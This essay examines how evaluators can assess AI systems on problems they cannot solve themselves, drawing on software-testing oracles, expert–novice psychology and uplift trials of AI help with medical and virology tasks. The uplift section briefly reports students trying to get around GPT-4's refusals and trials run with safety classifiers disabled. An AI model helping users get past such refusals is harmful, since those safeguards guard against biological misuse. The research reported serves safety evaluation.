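# Evaluating whether AI systems can solve problems that their human evaluators cannot

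## What does it mean to evaluate a system on problems the evaluator cannot solve?

Capability evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do. Usually the evaluator (the person or team that sets the test and judges the result) already has the answers. Evaluation is harder when the evaluator could not have solved the problem, because they may choose the wrong test, fail to get the system's best work, or accept a plausible but wrong answer. Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, so they need to know how much a test can establish when the system may be better at the task than its evaluators.

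Suppose an evaluator with no special training gives a system four tasks: factor a number several hundred digits long, prove an open mathematical conjecture, forecast next year's election, and choose a treatment for a patient. For the patient, the system picks a treatment that no doctor would choose. The evaluator couldn't do any of these tasks herself, but how well she can judge the system's answers differs from task to task.

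The evaluator can check the factors by multiplying them on a laptop and seeing whether she gets the original number. She cannot check the proof, though a few specialists could if they were willing to spend weeks reading it line by line. Nobody can check the election forecast until the result is known in a year, and even then one result is weak evidence, since a coin flip picks the winner of a two-candidate race half the time. The treatment is the hardest to evaluate. If the patient recovers, he might have recovered on the usual drug too, and nobody can observe what would have happened. A trial on many patients could show whether the treatment works on average, though it might not be approved because no doctor believes in the treatment, and it still wouldn't show whether the treatment helped this patient.

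So an answer may be checkable immediately, with expert labour, only later, or perhaps never. This has little to do with how hard the problem was to solve. No human could factor a number that size by hand, yet the factorization is the easiest of the four answers to check. Verification, which means establishing that a given answer is correct, is a separate task from finding the answer, and it can take much less work or much more.

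### Unsolved by whom?

"The evaluator cannot solve it" might mean that this evaluator cannot, or that no human ever has. If it is only this evaluator, she can rely on somebody else's knowledge. In most AI exams, experts write the questions and answers, and then anybody can run the test and count the marks. The experts' answers serve as the ground truth, the correct answer to a test item, known independently of the system under test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who labels the test items before the system sees them, from the evaluator, who assesses what the system produced. A good annotator can make up for what the evaluator doesn't know, but only if some human has solved the problem.

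It can be hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved or the evaluator just doesn't know of a solution. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from unsolved questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Rules about age, views and votes (a question had to be at least two years old and have no answers at all) cut roughly 3 million unanswered questions to 33,916. Screening by language models cut those to 7,685, and human reviewers kept 500. "Unsolved" here means that nobody had answered on the site where the question was posted, and they acknowledge that somebody may have solved one of the questions elsewhere. A correct answer from an AI system is useful to the person who asked either way, but it supports a much weaker claim about the system's ability if a solution had already been published.

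### The evaluator's three jobs

An evaluator has to pose the task, elicit the system's best effort, and judge the answer. Lack of skill can spoil each of these.

The evaluator first has to pose the problems. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that nobody can test an ability in the abstract, so the evaluator has to choose particular queries and a success condition for each one. In their example, we test whether a man can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries by showing him some vases and comparing his verdicts with what we already know. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike. An evaluator who knows nothing about Chinese porcelain could choose the wrong vases and never find out.

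An evaluator may also fail to think of the right ability to test. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) imagine a language model, trained partly on genomic data, that spots biological threats humans have missed and so would not have included in a test. Nie and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. They used language models, and then people, to decide which of their thousands of questions were well-defined and solvable in principle, so AI systems helped choose the questions as well as answer them.

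Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to get a system's best performance in a test, and it can change the result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of software flaw) in a benchmark named CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that provides a model with tools and a way of working. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had stopped after the first result would have underestimated the model by a factor of fourteen. An evaluator who doesn't know how people find software flaws would struggle to guess which tools a model needs to find them. Barnett and Thiergart expected later systems to depend less on such scaffolds, but they called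 this prediction very uncertain.

The remaining job is to judge the answers. Some tasks, such as chess, don't require this because there is a winner whether or not anyone understood the moves. Most tasks do, and a judge without an answer key can make systematic errors, which are worse than random ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of AI judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research, with ground truth computed from 45,441 experimental records. Without the reference answers, the agreement of the strongest judges fell to 0.557 on the κ scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Giving the judges relevant passages from the literature barely helped (0.576). Weaker judges reversed the ranking and put first the systems that answered from memory and made things up. The judges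 were language models, not people, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the questions and verdicts are not public, but it still clearly shows that a judge can prefer a wrong answer because it reads well enough.

The evaluator sees only a score, so a low one is hard to interpret. The system may be weak, the questions may have been bad, nobody may have found the right prompt, or the judge may have marked good answers wrong.

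### Ability and performance

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what a creature or system does on a given occasion. A score measures performance, which can be better or worse than competence would suggest. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the everyday examples of a student who cheats and performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics and performs badly.

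Babies can know something about gravity even though they drop their toys without any sign of expecting them to fall. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) explains that they may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They had the knowledge, but showing it by how they handled toys required a skill they lacked. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that could not reply in the format required by a test of reasoning about false beliefs, but could still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigned to the possible completions.

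Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in scare quotes and don't assume that models are agents. Roughly, a model "tries" to do X when its output is best described as directed at doing X. *Just aware enough* (2026) identifies three features of this account. Success has to be reliable, which rules out lucky guesses. The account separates competence from performance, so an unsuitable test format doesn't count against the model. And success must not be a coincidence, which rules out a model that memorised the answers or found a way to game the scoring.

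An evaluator also has to decide what counts as the system being tested. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it, including scaffolds and the method of sampling its output, as background conditions. On that view, the 5% and the 71% are both results for the same system, GPT-4 Turbo. Someone buying a finished product might reasonably count the whole product as the system instead. Either choice is defensible, but readers can't tell what an evaluator measured unless she states which one she made.

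### Why success and failure are different evidence

A lower bound is a level of ability that the system has been shown to reach, and an upper bound is a level that the evidence shows it does not reach. Upper bounds are harder to establish. A system can do something if there is *some* suitable way of running it in which it reliably succeeds, so one good demonstration is enough to show that it can. Showing that it cannot requires showing that *every* suitable way would fail. No number of failed attempts can show this by itself, because the evaluator has only tried the ways she thought of.

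Barnett and Thiergart write that when a system completes a task, this "conclusively establishes" the capability. That is a little too strong when the evaluator cannot solve the problem herself, since a single success may be luck or a memorised answer, and she may have marked a wrong answer right. She can reduce these doubts by repeating the test with fresh questions and paying for a second judge. Doubts about what a failure shows are harder to eliminate. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, a claim that needs separate examination.

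A failure can be some evidence that a system lacks an ability, though, if the test removes other obstacles to success. Chimpanzees that grow up around people never start talking, but this alone proves little, because they may have the wrong vocal tract for speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him American Sign Language, which needs no vocal tract. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone writes that after this we might feel safer concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, which seems right, although the conclusion is still not certain.

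A test can also stop being informative through saturation, when systems score so high that it no longer separates them or sets an upper limit on what they may be able to do. Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that two systems that both score 99% may differ a good deal in ability if the test has too few questions that only the better one could answer. The score still gives a lower bound on ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that transcripts of saturated tests still contain signs of how capable a model is, which in some domains appear in its reasoning and tool use. A judge still has to interpret those signs, however.

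### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before there were capable AI systems to test. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs that people write to find answers nobody knows. One example is a simulation of the airflow over a wing that no one has built. Engineers need the program because they don't know what the output should be, so they can't simply compare its output with the right one.

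Testers call any procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the lack of a good one is the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that it "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". Real oracles fall short of it in two ways. Write D(a) for "the oracle accepts behaviour a" and G(a) for "a really is correct". Then

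- the oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever it accepts is correct;
- the oracle is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts whatever is correct.

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a judge can be perfectly sound by rejecting every answer or perfectly complete by accepting every answer. For a lower bound, the evaluator needs a sound judge, because any wrong answer the judge accepts would count as a success. For an upper bound, she needs a complete judge, because otherwise some of the system's apparent failures may be correct answers that the judge did not recognise. She also needs good elicitation, which no judge can supply. Multiplying factors together is a sound and complete check of whether they give the original number, but a tired specialist reading 200-page proofs may accept flawed ones and reject correct ones.

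Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on test oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012, and only 56 of them dealt with cases where no automated oracle is available. In those cases, they write, the final source of information is the human, who may know informally what the program should do. Evaluators lack this knowledge when an AI system works on a problem beyond them.

Until recently, AI evaluators could mostly avoid the issue by writing a harder exam. By August 2025, Nie and colleagues could list well-known exams, once considered difficult, that leading models had already saturated, and they turned to questions with no known answers. In 2026, mathematicians had AI-written proofs of open problems to check.

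## How do experts differ from novices, and can a lesser expert recognise a greater one?

Psychologists have compared experts with novices for decades, and they have mostly found that experts see something different when they look at a problem, rather than just working faster. More effort may therefore not make up for an evaluator's lack of skill. If she can't follow a physics problem in an hour, she may not be able to follow it in a week, and ten people like her may not manage it together.

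### Chess masters and physicists

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters tended to consider good moves, while weaker players spent their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and didn't look noticeably further ahead. De Groot found a big difference when he showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did this almost perfectly, and players below that level did much worse.

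Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each saw positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After one five-second look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Then Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random. The master lost his whole advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

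So the master didn't have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he remembered familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", as single items. If short-term memory holds about five items, somebody who recalls more than 20 pieces must be storing four or five in each item. Recognising a position made almost no difference. In a further test with nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master recognised four, and scored 83% on those and 79% on the others.

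One player at each level is a tiny sample, although the results for real positions agree with de Groot's. The result for random positions probably understates the effect of skill, since most other experiments have found that stronger players keep some advantage even there.

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, found a similar difference in physics. They asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. Participants in both groups sorted the problems nearly the same way when they repeated the task. The number of piles did not distinguish the groups, since both averaged between eight and nine.

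The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems by the physical law that governs them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the wording and the objects had little in common. They also took longer on the first sort, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the governing law varied independently. Two of the problems differed only in their final question but required different laws. One novice used an expert's term to describe the problems' surface details. He grouped two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, but solving them required conservation of momentum.

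In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that even experts, who judged problems mostly by their underlying structure, did clearly worse when superficial similarities interfered.

These results help explain how an evaluator can choose the wrong test without noticing. Suppose she wants to know whether a system understands mechanics, so she picks ten problems about pulleys, springs and spinning discs. All ten might use the same law, which would make the test narrower than it looks. If the system solves one problem about an inclined plane and fails the next, she may conclude that it is erratic, when a physicist would see two problems with little in common.

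### Do time, tools or numbers help?

GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam from 2023, gave skilled non-experts web access and ample time, but they still scored far below the experts. The right answer was always among the options, so when the non-experts answered wrongly, they had failed to recognise it as well as to work it out.

People often need expertise to get much out of a tool, so it isn't surprising that web access didn't close the gap. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) reviews experiments that compared students with more experienced programmers, and the results are mixed. In one, extra annotations on software diagrams helped inexperienced people most, because experienced people could largely manage without them. In another, diagrams of how a program behaves over time helped experienced people but had no significant effect on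 inexperienced people.

People can also use the same tool for different purposes. In an eye-tracking study that Feitelson describes, programmers had to understand some code and could use a program that animated it as it ran. The more experienced programmers, who averaged about six years, read the code, formed a hypothesis and then ran an animation or two to check it. The less experienced ones, with about a year and a half, ran the animations to find out what the code did. More time with the animations wouldn't obviously make them work like the more experienced group.

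Still, Feitelson thinks "student" and "professional" are poor categories, because ability varies widely within each and the two overlap a lot. He recommends classifying people by what they can do. This seems right for evaluators too. A doctorate in chemistry is only a rough sign that somebody can judge a particular chemistry answer, and passing an exam may not be much better. In one study in his review, only 17% of first-year programming students had a consistently workable idea of what happens when a Java program assigns a reference, yet many of the others did well in the final exam.

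Adding more people helps only if each of them is right often enough. When a large group votes independently on a yes-or-no question, the majority is almost always right if each person has a better than 50% chance of being right, and almost always wrong if each has a lower chance than that. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) gives an example of a question that most people get wrong. When researchers asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the sun, respondents were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% correctly chose winter. If eleven such people voted independently, a majority would choose winter about 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for one person answering alone.

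The psychologist David Dunning makes the same point about organisations in *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), warning that the wisdom of crowds can mislead when too few people identify the best idea available.

### Recognising a better answer

But an evaluator only has to recognise the right answer, and most people can tell a good singer from a bad one even if they can't sing well themselves.

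In many fields, though, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, calls this a "double burden". If you don't know the rules of grammar, you will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to notice the errors, in your own writing or anyone else's. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that poor performers have little idea how poor they are. In one study of 141 students who had just sat a college exam, the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but thought they were near the 60th.

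For evaluators, the more important results concern judgments of other people's work. In 1999, Kruger and Dunning gave people a grammar test and later asked the best and worst performers to grade other people's tests. The best performers graded much more accurately. The graders also estimated their own percentile before and after seeing the other answers, and the table gives the average estimates.

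| Group | Grammar ability, before | Grammar ability, after | Test result, before | Test result, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 71.6 | 77.2 | 69.5 | 79.7 |
| Bottom quarter | 66.8 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 65.4 |

The top quarter saw that other people's answers were worse than they had assumed and raised their self-ratings. The bottom quarter were shown answers better than their own but didn't significantly change their self-ratings, and their average estimate of their test result rose slightly. The lack of a significant change doesn't prove that they learned nothing, and their rating of their grammar ability did drop by 3.5 points. But other researchers found the same difference between high and low performers among medical students who watched videos of their peers interviewing patients.

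If people can't tell which answers are better, they should also have trouble telling who is better. Dunning and Cone's "Cassandra quandary" is the claim that people spot worse performers more easily than better ones. (In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold the future correctly and nobody believed her.) This makes sense, because a stronger player can often say what a weaker one did wrong, but a weaker player may see a stronger one's move as a mistake if they would never have made it themselves.

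Software testers would call a judge like this an incomplete oracle, because she rejects some correct answers. If nearly all of those answers are above her level, a system that keeps improving may appear to level off at about her ability. Her verdicts are therefore poor evidence for an upper bound on the system's ability.

Weak judges can also be unsound, meaning that they accept wrong answers. Patton and Dunning describe an experiment in which one group saw scientific claims such as "pure alcohol contains more calories than fat" and another saw the same claims reversed. On average, people called the statements true well over half the time, although only one version of each could be right. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements and much better at rejecting false ones. An evaluator who can't reject false answers can't establish a reliable lower bound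 either.

Even a conscientious judge may have no idea how much she has missed. Dunning and a colleague sent psychology graduate students four studies to criticise, varying the number of planted flaws. The students' ratings of their own performance did not reflect how many flaws they had overlooked. In another study, people searched for words in grids of letters. On average, they thought they had missed 18 words but had actually missed 154, and their guesses had no significant correlation with the truth. They lowered their opinion of themselves when the experimenters told them how many words they had missed, so they were willing to take omissions into account but couldn't see them. A reviewer who finds no errors in an AI-written argument is in much the same position, because she can't tell how many she has missed.

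### The statistical criticisms

Some psychologists think that the Dunning–Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Their main argument is that test scores and self-ratings are imperfectly correlated, partly because luck affects scores, so the people with the lowest scores will on average have less extreme self-ratings (regression to the mean). Most people also rate themselves above average. Together, these two effects can make the bottom group greatly overrate itself, even if poor performers are no worse than others at judging their own ability.

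Dunning replies that pointing to a weak correlation only restates the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why people's beliefs about their performance match their actual performance so poorly. He and his colleagues also estimated how unreliable the tests were and corrected for it, but the overestimates hardly shrank.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) objected that everyone's self-rating goes up when a task feels easy and down when it feels hard. On a hard task, everyone should therefore rate themselves low, which would be about right for the worst performers and far off for the best. Three experiments largely supported this. Dunning answers that the experiments mostly used trivia questions, where people often know when they don't know the answer. He also points out that poor performers overestimate their raw scores, which don't require comparing themselves with anyone.

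Dunning's group tested whether people misjudge their scores because they don't try to be accurate or don't want to admit that they did badly. The group offered students $30 for estimating their score to within 5% and $100 for getting it exactly right. Their estimates were no more accurate than those of students who were offered nothing, and nobody won the $100.

Dunning is defending his own finding here. But even if the critics are right, their arguments mainly concern the gap between people's scores and their self-ratings. They don't explain away the finding that people who are bad at grammar are worse at grading other people's grammar, because Kruger and Dunning could check those grades against the correct answers. The same is true of the missed words in the letter grids. Regression alone also doesn't easily explain why good performers revised their ratings after seeing other people's work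 while poor performers did not. An evaluator can therefore be quite sceptical about the famous graph and still worry about her ability to judge.

However, in his answer to Burson and colleagues, Dunning argues that people overrate themselves only when they know enough to put together an answer that seems reasonable. For example, many sports fans think they could manage their team, but few people would volunteer to perform a triple bypass. If he is right, a complete outsider may be a less dangerous judge than somebody with a little training. An AI system might remove this protection by giving the outsider a plausible explanation to reason with.

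### Choosing between experts

An evaluator who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could have good reason to believe one of two experts who contradict each other, when she can't use any opinions of her own about the subject. Scientists, by contrast, can test a colleague's claims against what they already believe. They can then rely on the colleagues who did well on that test when they assess people they know less about.

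Goldman thinks that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can sometimes still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He lists five possible sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts by people qualified to rate them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these sources remain much more useful than others when no human expert is better than the system.

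A novice usually can't evaluate experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. But she may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none. Goldman counts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model can reply to any objection immediately and at length, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from how smoothly it replies. She may not learn much more from its having an answer to every objection, unless something equally capable is raising the objections. Researchers have tried to arrange this by having AI systems argue against each other.

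Most of us would start by checking whether other experts agree, but this is the first evidence we lose when the system is better than everyone. The evaluator could ask other AI systems, but Goldman's warning about relying on the number of people who agree applies fairly strongly to them. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand such followers seem to add nothing to the guru's word. Ten copies of one model are rather like these followers, and models from different companies may share errors if they learned from similar data.

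Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion that depends on another can sometimes add support. That seems fair, since someone who follows an expert might have had good reasons for choosing that expert. When a second AI system agrees with a first, the evaluator still needs to know whether the second had any good way of checking the first.

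In Goldman's account, a degree shows that established authorities have confirmed that someone knows the methods and basic facts of a field. An exam with known answers can provide similar confirmation for an AI system, but only up to the level of the people who wrote the exam.

The interests of the people involved also matter. An evaluator can see without knowing any chemistry that a company selling a system has a reason to report high scores. She can use this to judge how much to trust the company's report, but the report may still be correct.

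Track records are the best evidence of a system's expertise, because anybody can eventually check some of its claims. If a system has forecast a thousand elections and we know who won, we can count its successes without knowing how it made the forecasts. But to apply that record to a new problem, the evaluator has to decide whether the problem is similar to the old ones, and the undergraduates in Chi's experiment got this kind of judgment wrong. A system might have an excellent record on problems that look like the new one but require quite different knowledge.

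### From judging people to judging AI

In these experiments, people judged other people, and often both were students. Applying the results to AI systems is an inference, which is stronger for some findings than for others.

The double burden should carry over well to evaluating AI systems, because the deficit is in the judge. An evaluator who can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one will have the same trouble whether a person or an AI wrote it. The size of the effect could differ, though, because the gap between the best and worst students on a grammar test may be small compared with the gap between an evaluator and a system that outperforms every human in a field.

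The everyday signs of competence are unreliable for judging AI systems. With people, we rely on hesitation, reputation and the fact that abilities tend to come together, so that somebody who discusses a disease fluently has probably studied medicine. These connections can fail in AI systems. In the University of Michigan interview *Why we think we know more than we do*, Dunning calls AI the most interesting present-day example of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Patton and Dunning give some reasons why. Dunning asked a chatbot what people mean by eating a taco upside down, a phrase he had just invented, and it offered several meanings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialised questions, the weakest chatbots of April 2025 got 3% right but estimated that they had got over 80% right. Newer systems may estimate their own accuracy better, but an evaluator would have to measure that before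 relying on it.

Evaluators of AI have some advantages that Goldman's novice lacks. Goldman imagines hearing a man describe passing cars and then discovering that the man is blindfolded. You would then have no reason to believe him, even if you knew nothing about cars. An evaluator can often check an AI system in the same way by reading the record of its tool use. If the system reports running a calculation that isn't in the record, she can discount the answer without understanding the mathematics.

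An evaluator can build a track record for an AI model much faster than for a person. In an afternoon, a model can answer ten thousand test questions and answer the same one fifty times with the wording slightly changed, while no surgeon would do either. The evaluator would still need someone who understands the field to judge which questions resemble the problem she cares about.

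## What follows when novices fail at a task with an AI's help?

An evaluator who can't judge an AI system's advice can test whether the system helps other people complete a task. An uplift study does this by comparing people working with the system to similar people working without it. The evaluator has to recognise when somebody has completed the task, but she doesn't have to understand the advice. Researchers have run many of these studies to find out whether AI could help people do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon.

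If the novices with the system do no better than the novices without it, it doesn't follow that the system can't enable anyone to do the task, or that it is safe to release. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) find a similar assumption in AI developers' safety plans, that a model is unlikely to have dangerous abilities if evaluators can't get it to do well on the test tasks.

Novices can fail for reasons that have little to do with the information the system can provide. They may not know what to ask, which answer to trust, or how to carry out good instructions. A different model or setting might have changed the result. And if hardly anyone succeeds with or without the system, it may have helped even though the study's results don't show it.

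### Lay people with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a system's knowledge is lost when a person uses it to complete a task. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about someone with everyday symptoms, and revised them until they agreed on what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each read up to two scenarios, chose one of five courses of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice.

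The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Someone who saw only the participants' answers might have concluded that the models had little medical knowledge.

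In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they worked alone. The rate was lower partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

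Participants then lost about half of what remained. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants put 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One would expect this if judging a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one.

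The models sometimes made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers tried two substitutes for human participants, and neither reproduced these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which their human users scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their results didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard.

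Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. Their participants were also imagining symptoms rather than suffering from them. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit. Still, the study is a clear counterexample to the inference that a system can't do a task if novices fail at it with the system's help, because the participants failed at a task that the models could usually do.

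### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone on five tasks that together model a workflow in virology. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

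The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result rules out very little because so few people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

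Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have required about 75 people per group. At the rate they observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed one.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) This estimate is more informative than the main result because it makes a fivefold gain for similar novices look unlikely. But the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and the interval still includes both a doubling and a moderate reduction in the chance of success.

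There were also signs that the AI helped in ways the main measure couldn't detect. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was larger and significant. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, although the trial can't show whether they would.

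The participants may also have been poor at using the models. Everyone had four hours of training in AI use before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. On the task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more didn't do significantly better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

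### The same kind of models, on a screen

Novices got much more help from models of the same generation when they only had to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Access to several models multiplied the novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 compared with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

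The novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four problem sets where the researchers could compare them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the result less impressive. The samples were also small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and 47 people with one did the longer computing tasks.

Even so, the laboratory trial doesn't show that mid-2025 models had nothing useful to offer novices in biology. The two studies used some of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but differed in what the novices had to do with the answers. They also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the need for practical skill.

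Zhang and colleagues also found that the best model alone often beat the novices using it. On a molecular biology test, the model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253, so they could have nearly doubled their score by copying its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, though, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone 0.211, so people sometimes improved on what the model could do alone.

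The novices with AI didn't simply believe whatever they read. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. But when they reported being completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. (The novices without AI were right about 35% of the time at that level of confidence.)

### Do experts get more out of the same system?

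Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions, spot wrong answers and fit good suggestions into work they already understand. If so, a trial on novices could miss most of the help a system gives a trained biologist. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

The best-known early trial to include both experts and novices is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 novices who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of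 10 and the novices' by 0.25.

Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The experts' larger gain is also hard to interpret, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI read a small sample of the conversations and found that the experts asked more detailed questions, but the trial can't separate the effect of better questions from the effect of a model that answered them directly.

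OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the results. OpenAI reported that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical tests are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm.

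One way to act on that point is to decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying and then check whether the trial rules it out, which the label "not significant" doesn't show. If a doubling would be worrying, the laboratory trial isn't reassuring enough, since both of its intervals extend to 2.62. If only a fivefold increase would matter, the trial is fairly reassuring about people like its participants using those models.

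In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how expert and intermediate users of a business software platform talk to an assistant, using 417 queries from experts and 781 from intermediate users. The experts wrote longer sentences (11.0 words on average, versus 9.7) and used almost twice as many of the platform's technical terms. The comparison included no novices, so the researchers had to assume that novices would differ from experts in the same direction.

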